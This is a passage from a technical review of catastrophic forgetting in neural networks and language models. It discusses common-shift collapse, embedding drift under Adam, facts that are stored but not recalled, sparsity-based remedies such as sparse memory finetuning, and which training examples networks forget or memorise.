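$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where $\mu$ is the same for all facts, $e_i$ is a random direction of the fact's own, and $\alpha$ is the cosine between any two keys, apart from small random deviations. Real keys have a common part too, because every question about a hometown has much the same wording. A first weight matrix turns the key into a hidden state, a normalisation layer rescales the hidden state to a fixed length, and a second matrix gives each possible answer a score.

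As in the linear memory, training on a new fact moves an old fact's hidden state in proportion to the overlap of their keys. Since that overlap is about $\alpha$ for every pair, all the old hidden states move at nearly the same velocity,

$$\dot h_{\text{old}}\approx-\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the slope of the loss with respect to the hidden state, averaged over the new facts.

This average is large if the new answers all lie in the second half. At first, the model's predictions for the new people are spread over both halves, so every new fact pushes probability towards the second half. The pushes towards particular answers differ from fact to fact and mostly cancel. With set C, the pushes between halves also cancel, so there is no collapse.

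Suppose Boston is a first-half answer and the hometown of somebody in A. The common shift raises the scores of the second-half cities, so the model now names one of them, even though Boston still outscores the other first-half cities. The facts in B already have second-half answers, so the shift does them little harm.

Normalisation makes the collapse worse. If the common part of a hidden state grows as long as the part specific to one fact, rescaling the state to its fixed length shrinks the specific part by 29%. In the simulations, that part shrank by about a third.

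Normalisation also drives the recovery. Let $s$ be the length of the common shift, $\sigma$ the length of the individual parts and $d$ the width of the network. Palit and colleagues derive

$$\dot s=\alpha\sqrt d\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\,\gamma_{\text{shared}}-s\,\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ measures how far the common direction favours the correct answers to the new facts over the model's present predictions, and $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. At first the individual parts strongly favour wrong answers, so $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative, and training improves the predictions by letting the common shift outweigh them. Soon the predictions fall in the correct half of the cities, and because the common direction does not distinguish between cities within that half, $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ drops to about zero.

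Once the model has learned the new facts individually, $\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive. The shift now suppresses correct answers, so training reduces it. The same weights produce the hidden states of the old facts, so these move back too. The reversal comes late because individual learning is slow. With 128 new facts and $\alpha=0.5$, a fact's own error has only 1/64 of the weight of the common error. Without normalisation, the shift doesn't weaken the individual parts, so training doesn't reverse it and the collapse is permanent.

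The erosion instead comes from slight overlap between the random parts of old and new keys. Each new fact shifts each old one a little in its own direction. These shifts accumulate, and no term in the equations reverses them. When the minimal model got an old fact wrong, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as that of a randomly chosen new fact. Kaplan and colleagues' account of forgetting through overlap would predict such errors.

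### Removing the common shift

If the shift alone causes the collapse, subtracting it should bring the old facts back. For each attribute, Palit and colleagues averaged the change in the answer scores over all the facts in A and subtracted that average from each fact's scores. The collapse disappeared, and only the slow decline remained. This is good evidence that the facts were still stored, because the correction is the same for everybody in A and so can't contain anyone's hometown. In the minimal model, removing the part of the weight update that produces the shift raised recall at the lowest point from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it still raised recall from 55% to 91%.

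Preventing the shift throughout training stopped the minimal model's recall from collapsing but gave no lasting benefit. After 5,000 steps, the model recalled 45% of the old facts, compared with 51% without the protection. Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the other 112 facts' recall at its lowest point from 17% to 50%, but their final recall only from 54% to 62%. The replayed facts counteract a shift that all the old facts share, which may also be why rehearsing some associations restored others in Hinton and Plaut's network.

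The collapse was deeper at higher learning rates, so some of the extra forgetting that high rates cause is temporary, at least in this setting.

### Arbitrary and real facts in a language model

Palit and colleagues next fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. The old facts were 422 common ones, such as the headquarters of companies. Before fine-tuning, the model's top prediction was correct for 87% of them. They trained it in one run on invented people with random employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages, and in the other on the manufacturers of real products unfamiliar to the model. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

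The researchers then edited the weights in 112 matrices. They used singular value decomposition to split the update to each matrix into a sum of simple grids, each the product of two vectors, and removed the largest grid.

| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled | Old, after the edit | New facts recalled | New, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% | 1% |
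| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% | 66% |

Removing a random grid of the same size had no effect on the old facts. The edit also lowered recall of the new facts, so part of its benefit may come from undoing the new training. For real products at step 400, the edited model recalled 79% of the old facts and 66% of the new. When ordinary training first reached 66% on the new facts, the model still recalled 72% of the old, so seven of the 24 points that the edit restored go beyond what stopping earlier would have achieved.

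Without the edit, old facts returned only in the run with invented people. The minimal model offers an explanation. An invented name gives no information about the person's employer, so the common direction stops being useful once the predictions have moved to the right group of answers, and training removes it. A product's type does help predict its manufacturer, so the common direction keeps improving the predictions for new products, $\gamma_{\text{shared}}$ stays positive, and the shift remains. If this explanation is right, the shared patterns that help a model learn new facts quickly also keep the old facts hidden.

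Palit and colleagues acknowledge that the two runs also differed in other ways. There were 407 manufacturers but only 66 answers for the invented people, and the model learned the products much faster. A better-controlled test would shuffle the manufacturers among the same products, which would remove the hint and leave the names and answers unchanged. If the explanation is correct, the old facts should then recover.

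### Forgetting in the output embeddings

A language model scores each token $t$ by multiplying the hidden state $h$ by a vector $w_t$, the token's output embedding. Palit and colleagues explain the collapse mainly through changes in $h$. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trace much of the forgetting in their models to changes in $w_t$.

In one experiment, eight models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters trained on 40 million tokens of Korean, and forgetting was measured as the rise in their loss on English text and code. In five of the models, freezing the entries of the output embeddings that received the smallest gradients reduced forgetting by 31–51%, and the models learned as much Korean as they did without freezing. Freezing the corresponding entries of the input embeddings made almost no difference.

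The damage comes from tokens that the Korean text hardly ever uses. At every position, training lowers the score of each token that did not occur, in proportion to the probability $p_t$ that the model gave it. A token that does occur gets pulled back up, but an absent one only gets pushed down. These pushes are tiny. The usual optimiser, Adam, nevertheless turns them into large steps, because it divides the average gradient of each weight by the gradient's typical size. For a gradient that stays at $g$, the step is

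$$\eta\,\frac{g}{|g|+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a small constant, normally $10^{-8}$. A steady gradient of $5\times10^{-8}$ then produces 83% of a full step. With $\epsilon=10^{-4}$ it produces 0.05%.

Han and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ to $10^{-4}$ for the output embeddings alone, which removed 39–68% of the forgetting in seven models, again without reducing how much the models learned. They left out the smallest model because its training broke down at its best learning rate. In the 410-million-parameter model, the change had little effect in two of six runs. Freezing the bottom layers, a remedy associated with Zheng and colleagues, made forgetting slightly worse in a model with half a billion parameters and reduced its learning by 11%.

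Repairing the embeddings after training hardly worked. In the three models examined, the vectors of absent tokens had moved mostly in one common direction, which accounted for 66–81% of their squared displacement. Subtracting this common shift reversed at most 4.6% of the forgetting, although it looks like the one in Palit and colleagues' experiments. Han and colleagues found that the rest of the displacement compensated for the drift. Removing that part instead increased forgetting by a factor of 1.6 to 2.4.

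### Whether the two studies measure the same loss

Palit and colleagues count the facts for which the right answer ranks first. Han and colleagues average the loss over all the tokens in a text, which can rise even if every right answer keeps its rank. If all the English tokens became less probable by the same factor, the loss on English would rise, but the model would still rank the possible next English words in the same order. There is some evidence that the forgetting involved more than such a uniform shift. In a separate experiment with mathematical text, a 6.9-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks fell by 3.2 points with ordinary training and by 0.5 with a raised $\epsilon$.

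Protection during training prevents both erasure of information and loss of access to it. The 39–68% figure therefore shows which weight changes cause forgetting, but not whether the information would have been erased without the protection.

Both studies used OLMo 2 1B, but their results seem hard to reconcile. Palit and colleagues' edit brought the loss on ordinary text back close to its original value without touching the output embeddings, so changes in those embeddings can't have contributed much to the increase in loss. A likely reason for the difference is the learning rate, which was ten to thirty times higher in Han and colleagues' experiments with this model. Adam moves the embeddings of absent tokens by nearly a full step at each update, so a higher rate moves them much further. This effect could not have appeared in Palit and colleagues' minimal model, which was trained with plain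 gradient descent, where tiny gradients produce tiny steps.

A useful test of the models trained on Korean would measure recall of single facts by ranking each English answer only against other English answers. If most of the right answers still ranked first, the models would still store those facts but have lost access to them, as with set A.

### Repairs that use the original weights

Han and colleagues found poor recovery when they edited selected embeddings. In a related experiment with 1% replay, they instead moved all of a model's weights part of the way back to their original values. Moving the weights 5% of the way reversed 11% of the forgetting and lost 1% of the Korean learned. Moving them halfway reversed 81% of the forgetting and lost 30% of the Korean. Moving them all the way would reverse all the forgetting, but it would not show whether the trained model still stored the old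 knowledge, because the original weights contain that knowledge.

The same problem affects *Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026), which repairs fine-tuned models using only their weights from before and after fine-tuning. Abro and Tahir fine-tuned two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on seven tasks each and tested them on nine other benchmarks. Of the 126 scores, 30 had fallen by at least three percentage points. Their method decomposes each weight update into grids, as Palit and colleagues do, but keeps the largest and discards the rest as noise. It reversed 81% of the damage on average, and the models kept 97% of their accuracy on the tasks they had been fine-tuned for. Moving all the weights part of the way back to their original values reversed 76%, but preserved fewer of the incidental improvements from fine-tuning.

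Discarding the largest grid helps in one study and keeping it helps in the other, perhaps because the grid carries different information in each. In Palit and colleagues' transformers, the largest grid matched the common shift closely at the bottom of the collapse and much less closely by the end of training. In a fully fine-tuned model, the largest grids may mostly carry the new skill.

Such a repair is useful whether or not the damaged weights still store the facts, but it is an ambiguous test of storage, because subtracting part of an update also restores part of the original weights. If random noise had destroyed a fact, removing the noise would restore the fact from the original copy. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much information the edit could add. One average shift per attribute can't contain thousands of separate facts, but an edit that moves the weights halfway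 back to their original values easily could. The spontaneous recovery of set A avoids this problem because the model received neither old weights nor old facts.

### Facts that models encode but do not recall

Access can also fail in models that have not forgotten anything. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026). They counted a fact as encoded if a model, given the passage leading up to it, could usually either continue the passage with the fact or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as known if the model usually answered each of four questions about it correctly, two asking for its object and two for its subject.

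GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts, but could not recall 25–33% without writing out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning let the models recall 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not know directly. The models were worse at answering questions in the reverse direction, but they recognised the right answers to these questions just as well in multiple-choice tests.

The size of the gap depends partly on the definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes at least one of two tests, but it counts as known only if the model answers all four questions correctly. A model with an independent 92% chance of answering each question correctly would answer all four for only 72% of the facts. The passages, typically about 100 words long, may also let a model infer some answers it has not stored. Calderon and colleagues excluded answers that seemed easy to guess and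 did not allow reasoning in the encoding tests. Running the same tests on events after a model's training data ends would show how often it can answer from the passage alone.

A cue with no content avoids this difficulty. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Compared with no reasoning, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The repeated sentence contains no facts, so the additional correct answers must have come from the weights. Repeating the sentence worked better than including it once, apparently because the model can use the extra tokens for further computation. Real reasoning helped even more, largely because it brought up related facts.

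Both studies show that an ordinary question can easily fail to retrieve stored information, but neither measured forgetting, since neither compared a model before and after further training. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) adds that models do not reason in the way that best recalls facts unless prompted or trained to do so.

### What a failed recovery proves

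Calderon and colleagues note that a fact may still be encoded even if it fails both encoding tests. The failure of one recovery method also proves little. Han and colleagues recovered almost nothing by editing selected embeddings, although other methods could largely reverse the damage.

A method's failure to recover forgotten facts is stronger evidence of erasure if the same method has succeeded on a network known to contain hidden facts. Palit and colleagues' transformer would be a suitable test case at the lowest point of its collapse, because many of the missing facts later return by themselves. If a method finds those facts but not the ones lost to erosion, erasure more plausibly explains the erosion. The evidence on erosion is still limited. Subtracting the common shift does not reverse it, but Palit and colleagues did not try relearning or probes on the eroded facts.

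If new random facts took up every bit in the weights, nothing old could remain, so the counting bound could in principle prove erasure without any search for traces of old facts. But the measured capacities are far below the number of bits in the weights, so traces could remain that no current test can detect.

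## Experiments that vary sparsity

If items interfere because they share units and weights, a network should forget less when each item uses fewer of them. A network can be sparse in its activity (few units respond to any one input), in its updates (training changes few weights at each step) or in its weights (most of them are zero). None of these kinds of sparsity implies the others. For instance, all of a network's units may be active even when most of its weights are zero.

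### Few active units

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, tried to reduce forgetting by making hidden representations overlap less. French measured the overlap of two representations by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging over the units. For example, (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2) have an overlap of 0.3.

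French's remedy, activation sharpening, makes the $k$ most active hidden units slightly more active at every step and the others slightly less:

$$A_{\text{new}}=A+\alpha(1-A)\ \text{ for the top } k,\qquad A_{\text{new}}=A-\alpha A\ \text{ for the rest}$$

The program treats the difference between the old and new activations as an error and adjusts the weights leading into the hidden layer to reduce that error. Over many steps, each input comes to activate only a few units strongly. This protects old items because the change in a weight leaving a unit is proportional to that unit's activation, so the outgoing weights of nearly inactive units barely change.

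The test network had eight input, eight hidden and eight output units. It learned 11 associations, then a new one, and French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn one of the old associations. The average over 20 runs was 330 cycles with ordinary training, 81 with one sharpened unit, 53 with two, 175 with three and 326 with four. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that gives every input its own combination. Eight hidden units provide only eight single units but 28 pairs, so 11 associations require two sharpened units, the number that gave the fastest relearning. However, French did not compare how long each kind of network took to learn a wholly new association, so some of the reduction may reflect faster learning in general.

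Overlap also lets a network generalise. The inner product through which a correction disturbs an old answer also extends the correction to similar inputs the network has never seen. A look-up table has no overlap and forgets nothing, but it has no answer for an input it doesn't contain. French therefore expected sharpening to reduce generalisation somewhat.

Later evidence was mixed. French's workshop summary, *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, describes simulations by the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky in which sharpening reduced interference without harming generalisation. Methods that narrowed the range of inputs each hidden unit responds to did harm generalisation. Sharpening also failed on large data sets, because a code that uses very few units has too few distinct patterns.

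Larger layers can form far more patterns of active units. If each input activates $k$ of $n$ units at random, two inputs share $k^2/n$ active units on average. With 50 of 1,000 units active, that is 2.5 units, or 5% of each representation. But training does not choose units at random, and if the same few units respond to most inputs, the overlap stays high. *Sparse Distributed Memory is a Continual Learner* (2023) describes a network that uses a winner-take-all rule, which keeps only the $k$ most active units in a layer switched on. When fewer units took part in learning overall, new tasks overwrote more of them and forgetting increased. To avoid catastrophic forgetting, the network also needed normalised, non-negative weights and data and no bias terms (constants added to each unit's input).

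Activity can also be too sparse. In *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), raising the share of active units from 5% to 25% increased a network's accuracy on image features from 40.9% to 42.9% when the data arrived in sequence, and from 38.3% to 46.4% when they did not. Forgetting also fell slightly. *Episodic looking* (2026), whose network has 32 active units in its basic hidden layer, argues that sparse activity helps rapid learning most where generalisation is not strictly required, a description that fits arbitrary facts.

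Winner-take-all limits which units send signals forward. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (2025) proposes a unit whose slope, like its output, is zero for most inputs. A weight's gradient is proportional to the slope of the unit it feeds into, so most incoming weights also stay unchanged.

### Which features survive

A layer can store features in superposition even when all its units are active. Two studies from 2026 track individual features stored this way as a network learns a sequence of tasks. In their toy experiments, sparsity means that each input contains only a few of the possible features.

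Masip and colleagues measure how much of a layer belongs to feature $i$ by its allocated capacity,

$$C_i=\frac{(\phi_i\cdot\phi_i)^2}{\sum_j(\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)^2}$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature's vector and the sum includes $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.7 have a capacity of 0.67 each. If the first shrinks to half its length, which Masip and colleagues call fading, its capacity drops to 0.34 and that of the second rises to 0.89.

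In a toy model by Masip and colleagues, 80 features share 20 dimensions, and the network learns five tasks in turn. Forgetting was close to zero when the tasks had no active features in common. When all features were active in every task, forgetting, on a scale where 1 is complete loss, was 0.21 if the features kept the same meaning for the answers from task to task, 0.33 if that meaning was reversed, and 0.36 if the old features were irrelevant to the new task. They attribute the last figure to the fact that training does not reward preserving a feature that is active but useless. Adding layers made forgetting worse, even when the tasks had no features in common.

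Wasilewski, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting*, used invented data too, but trained with replay. A fixed random network turned each combination of features into a signal, and a second network learned to classify the signals after squeezing them through a narrow layer, only five or nine units wide in some versions. The researchers presented one feature at a time and recorded the length of the resulting vector, $R$, as the strength of the feature. They measured its overlap with the others as

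$$S_i=\sum_{j\ne i}(\phi_j\cdot\hat\phi_i)^2$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the vector scaled to length 1. They then fitted an equation that predicts how fast $R$ grows or shrinks from $R$, $S$ and the time since the feature first appeared.

Features that were both weak and heavily overlapped faded fastest, especially soon after they first appeared. Strong features faded little despite overlap. When inputs contained fewer features, the network's features overlapped more but also tended to be stronger, so greater superposition did not always mean more forgetting.

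The two studies' measures are closely related. Substituting $R$ and $S$ into the formula for allocated capacity gives

$$C_i=\frac{R_i^2}{R_i^2+S_i}$$

so the weak, overlapped features that faded fastest are exactly those with a low allocated capacity.

This is only indirect evidence about forgetting, because a shorter vector does not necessarily mean a wrong answer. Wasilewski and colleagues acknowledge that they did not link fading to accuracy and that their tasks never shared features. The coefficients of their fitted equation also varied between runs, though the main effects kept the same direction.

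The features of a real network aren't known in advance, so Masip and colleagues estimated them with a crosscoder, a network trained to describe the activations of several copies of a model using one shared list of features. They applied it to a transformer that learned ten classes of images two at a time, with a separate output layer for each pair. As accuracy on the old pairs fell, the vectors for their most important features in the second-to-last layer became shorter, but the directions of those vectors overlapped about as much as before. Rebuilding the old output layers from the changed feature vectors restored accuracy for the first pair but hardly helped the others. The researchers concluded that accuracy fell mainly because the vectors became shorter, rather than because the output layers no longer matched the features.

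That conclusion is tentative, because a faded feature can be amplified again unless noise or other features drown it out, and the crosscoder finds only approximate features. Overlap was also higher in a variant where all the classes shared one output layer. In the original experiment, two earlier layers gained capacity instead of losing it.

Strength also seems to matter in larger models. In Kaplan and colleagues' language models, fine-tuning did the most damage to facts that the models had predicted with the least certainty.

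### Few non-zero weights

Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest in magnitude, so that the network needs less memory and computation. The grid that stored two facts at the start of this report had the entries 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and 1.4. Pruning the two small entries, which are half the weights, changes the answer (1, 1) to (0.84, 1.12) and the answer (1, −1) to (1.12, −0.84). Both results are still closest to the right answer.

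Pruning a large network adds a small error to the score of every answer. The network still answers an item correctly if the right answer was ahead by more than that error, so it should lose the items with the narrowest margins first. Average accuracy may barely change if those items are rare.

Hooker and colleagues observed this pattern in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019). They trained many image classifiers with and without pruning and looked for images whose most common predicted label differed between the two groups. Overall accuracy was similar, but the affected images were disproportionately atypical, mislabelled or hard for people to classify. The pruning happened gradually during training, so the pruned networks may never have learned some of these images.

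Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which adds an error similar to that from sparsity, though it is not a form of sparsity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models tolerated rounding to 8 bits but lost most of their capacity at 4 bits. Total capacity does not show which facts are lost first. An experiment could test whether rare facts are by training a model on invented facts that appear with known, unequal frequencies, then pruning or rounding its weights in steps.

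### Few updated weights

Pruning removes weights for good, whereas sparse updating keeps them all and changes only a few at a time. The main version for language models relies on memory layers. A memory layer replaces a feed-forward layer with a large table of slots, each containing a trainable key and a trainable value. For every token, the layer compares a query with the keys, selects the slots that match best, and adds up their values $v_i$ with weights $p_i$ that depend on the quality of the match:

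$$y=\sum_i p_i v_i$$

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, put one such layer with a million slots into a model of 1.3 billion parameters. Each token reads 32 slots in each of four parallel look-ups, 128 in all. Fine-tuning changes only the values of a selected set of slots $U$ and leaves the keys and the rest of the model fixed. If $e_{\text{new}}$ is the correction that a new item calls for in $y$, one step of plain gradient descent changes the sum for an old item by

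$$\Delta y_{\text{old}}=\eta\,e_{\text{new}}\sum_{i\in U}p_i^{\text{old}}\,p_i^{\text{new}}$$

This is the interference formula for a linear associative memory, with the sparse vector of slot weights as the key. An update for a new item can disturb an old one only through slots in $U$ that the model reads for both.

Two random selections of 128 slots from a million would almost never overlap. In practice, however, some slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and a great many texts read them. Lin and colleagues avoid changing those slots by using TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document. The score of slot $i$ is

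$$\frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)}\cdot\log\frac{|B|+1}{b(i)+1}$$

where $c(i)$ counts how often the current batch reads the slot, $|B|$ is the number of batches in a background sample of pretraining text, and $b(i)$ is the number of those batches that read the slot. Take two slots that each account for 1% of the current reads, with 1,000 background batches. If 5 of those batches read the first slot and 900 read the second, the first scores about 49 times higher. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots.

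The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one at a time, with a batch of paraphrases for each, and let 500 slots change per step. They tested old knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. The F1 score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. These losses are relative to a low starting score. The ordinary model scored about 0.14 out of 1 in runs whose learning rate was too low to change it, so an 89% loss is a drop of only about 0.12.

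The amount learned doesn't explain this difference, since Lin and colleagues report the same level of learning for all three methods. They also varied each method's main settings and plotted new learning against the loss on a separate test of common sense, and sparse updating gave the best trade-off. But the models differed in more than the sparsity of their updates. The one with the memory layer knew more before fine-tuning, and the methods used different optimisers, with plain gradient descent (SGD) for sparse updating and AdamW for the others. When all three used AdamW, sparse updating still forgot less while learning a similar amount, though its advantage was smaller.

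Comparisons within the memory model are therefore more informative. Updating every slot read for a batch produced about as much learning as updating only the selected slots, but more forgetting. Choosing the same number of slots by how often they were read for the current batch, without regard to the background text, also caused more forgetting for about the same learning. Forgetting therefore depends on which slots training changes as well as how many.

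A fact also seems to need few slots. Lin and colleagues counted the slots shared by a question and all the paraphrases of its answer, and typically found 100 to 500. In two of the three examples they print, training 25 slots was enough for the model to answer correctly; the third needed 100.

Mixture-of-experts models, another common sparse design, send each token through only a few of their feed-forward networks, called experts. Lin and colleagues describe a memory layer as an extreme case with one tiny expert per slot. The size of the experts probably affects interference. If 2 of 64 experts were chosen at random for each token, two tokens would share about 3% of their active expert weights on average, compared with 0.013% for 128 slots out of a million. Real routers send similar tokens to the same experts, which increases the overlap. Masip and colleagues conjecture that mixture-of-experts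 models may reduce forgetting by keeping features apart, but they did not test one.

### Whether sparse methods learn as much

Lin and colleagues pretrained their model with its memory layer. Two studies by one group at the University of Michigan instead added memory layers to Qwen-2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters. In the first, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced some of the feed-forward layers with memory layers and trained these on general conversations before teaching the model trivia. With sparse updates, the model learned quickly and forgot little. With full fine-tuning, it learned less and also became worse at mathematics problems. Because full fine-tuning did worse on both learning and forgetting, it may simply have had poor settings, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of sparsity.

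In the second study, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained the model on 60,000 multiple-choice medical exam questions. They measured forgetting by accuracy on trivia questions and by perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better. One version replaced feed-forward layers with memory layers, and the others added memory layers alongside the feed-forward layers. The last sparse version could also adjust how strongly the memory affected the model. The table gives results for one rule for choosing slots, which uses the KL divergence to compare current reads with reads on background text.

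| Method | Medical questions, change in points | Trivia, change in points | Perplexity (13.1 before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, memory replaces layers | +1.0 | −7.7 | 16.6 |
| Sparse, memory added | +2.5 | −0.4 | 12.7 |
| Sparse, memory added, adjustable strength | +3.4 | −3.3 | 13.1 |
| LoRA | +4.6 | −6.3 | 15.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | +5.4 | −9.3 | 18.9 |

Among the methods that kept the original layers, those that learned more also forgot more trivia, so part of the advantage of sparse updating may come from learning less. A rough correction is to assume that LoRA's trivia loss grew in proportion to its medical gain. At a medical gain of 2.5 points, LoRA would then have lost about 3.4 points on trivia, compared with 0.4 for the sparse method. At a gain of 3.4 points, it would have lost about 4.7, compared with 3.3. Under this assumption, the benefit shrinks as the sparse method learns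 more, and the second difference, about 1.4 points, is smaller than the sparse result's standard deviation between runs, 1.8 points. Measuring LoRA at intermediate points in training and at lower learning rates would test the assumption.

The first row of the table shows that sparse updates can't prevent damage from other changes to the model. Replacing the original layers discarded what they stored, and the memory layers did not recover all of it. Even when the memory was added without replacing any layers, its initial training on 50,000 assistant responses may have affected the scores. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of this training from that of the sparse updates.

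Their updates may also have been less sparse than intended. At each step, the program zeroed the gradient for all but 512 slots in each memory layer, leaving about 1.4 million trainable parameters, compared with 9 million for LoRA. But different batches select different slots, so the whole run could change up to 44 million. They also used AdamW, whose momentum and weight decay can change a slot even when its gradient is zero. Lin and colleagues warn that the optimizer can interact with sparse updates in such ways, and in their experiments, switching from AdamW to plain gradient descent reduced forgetting further.

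*Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation* (2025) compared sparse and dense updates in CobwebNN, a small image classifier, and found no substantial difference in learning or forgetting. The paper calls this result inconclusive because other parts of the design may have had a larger effect. A fairer test of sparsity would keep the architecture, optimiser and starting weights the same, vary only the number and choice of weights that training can change, and compare forgetting at equal levels of new learning. Lin and colleagues' comparisons within one memory model come closest to this, but they cover only fact learning in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

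## Which items are kept in large training runs and released models

Average forgetting scores do not show which items a network loses, so researchers have tracked individual examples through training and tested finished models on facts of varying rarity.

### Images that networks keep forgetting

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, trained image classifiers over many passes through a shuffled training set. Each time an image came up, they recorded whether the network classified it correctly. They counted a forgetting event whenever the network misclassified an image it had classified correctly the time before. These counts are minimums because the network may forget and relearn an image between appearances.

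Across five separate runs, the networks learned and never forgot the same 91.7% of a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, the figure was 31.3%. A single lapse in any run was enough to exclude an image. Shuffling the pixels of every digit in the same fixed order lowered the figure for the digits to 75.3%. Shuffling removes no information, but it breaks up the local patterns that this type of network is designed to detect. How easily a network forgets an item therefore depends partly on how well the network's design suits that item.

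The network tended to forget the same images in different runs. The number of forgetting events per image had an average correlation of 0.89 between pairs of runs. As a control, the researchers shuffled the weight updates so that they kept a similar size but lost their direction. Under these random updates, the network forgot an image at most twice and usually less than once.

The most forgotten photographs tended to be unusual, such as a truck against a brown background. To test this more directly, Toneva and colleagues gave random labels to 20% of the photographs. The network forgot these far more often than the same photographs with their original labels, and at some point forgot every one that it had learned. Heavy noise in the pixels had a similar effect.

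The formula for interference suggests why. A training step on one clear photograph of a plane also improves the outputs for similar photographs, so a typical image is reinforced between its own appearances. When an image is mislabelled, steps on similar images push its output away from its assigned label.

Another of their experiments fits this explanation. The researchers took 5,000 photographs that the network had never forgotten and 5,000 that it had forgotten at least once, and trained a new network on the two groups in turn. Training on the forgettable group caused little forgetting of the other group, but training on the unforgettable group caused severe forgetting of the forgettable one. A network retrained without the 30% of photographs that had the fewest forgetting events was about as accurate on new photographs as one trained on the full set, while removing photographs at random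 reduced accuracy quickly.

These counts describe lapses during training, and most of them are temporary. The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) notes that networks with such lapses can still finish training with every example correct. Toneva and colleagues also ranked images that the network never learned as if they had been forgotten infinitely often, so the top of their list includes these images as well as ones the network repeatedly forgot.

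### Why rare cases have to be memorised

Networks usually end up fitting even the unusual and mislabelled examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that this improves their predictions on new data. The argument starts from a definition of memorisation that compares training with and without one example. Let $S$ be the training set, $S^{\setminus i}$ the same set without example $i$, and $h$ the network that training produces. Then

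$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr_{h\leftarrow S}[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr_{h\leftarrow S^{\setminus i}}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

An example has a memorisation score of 0.75 if networks label it correctly 95% of the time after training with it and 20% of the time after training without it. The average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data. A classifier that gets 100% of its training images right and 70% of new ones has an average memorisation score of about 0.3.

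If each class consists of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird in different poses, and most of them are rare, a large training set will contain many with exactly one example each. Some are so rare that they will hardly ever turn up again, so memorising their labels brings almost no benefit. Others have a frequency of around one in $n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set, and are likely to matter later. One example isn't enough to tell these cases apart, so a learner has to memorise them all to be sure of getting the useful ones right.

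Feldman proved that each of these single examples that the learner gets wrong adds at least $\tau$ to its expected error on new data, compared with the best possible learner:

$$\tau=\frac{\mathbb E\left[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}{\mathbb E\left[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\right]}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are over its possible frequencies. The fraction is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once in $n$ examples.

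Feldman's numerical example has 50,000 training examples and 50,000 subpopulations, with the $i$-th most common subpopulation having a frequency proportional to $1/i$. This makes $\tau$ about 0.47/50,000, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation. About 17% of the training examples are the only one from their subpopulation. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guessed the labels of these examples would get 90% of them wrong. This would raise its error by about $0.17\times0.9\times0.47$, or 7 percentage points, above the best possible error of around 15%.

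The proof applies when the learner can't infer a rare example's label from the rest of the data. It doesn't apply to a mislabelled example from a common subpopulation, because the learner can infer the right label from the other examples, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

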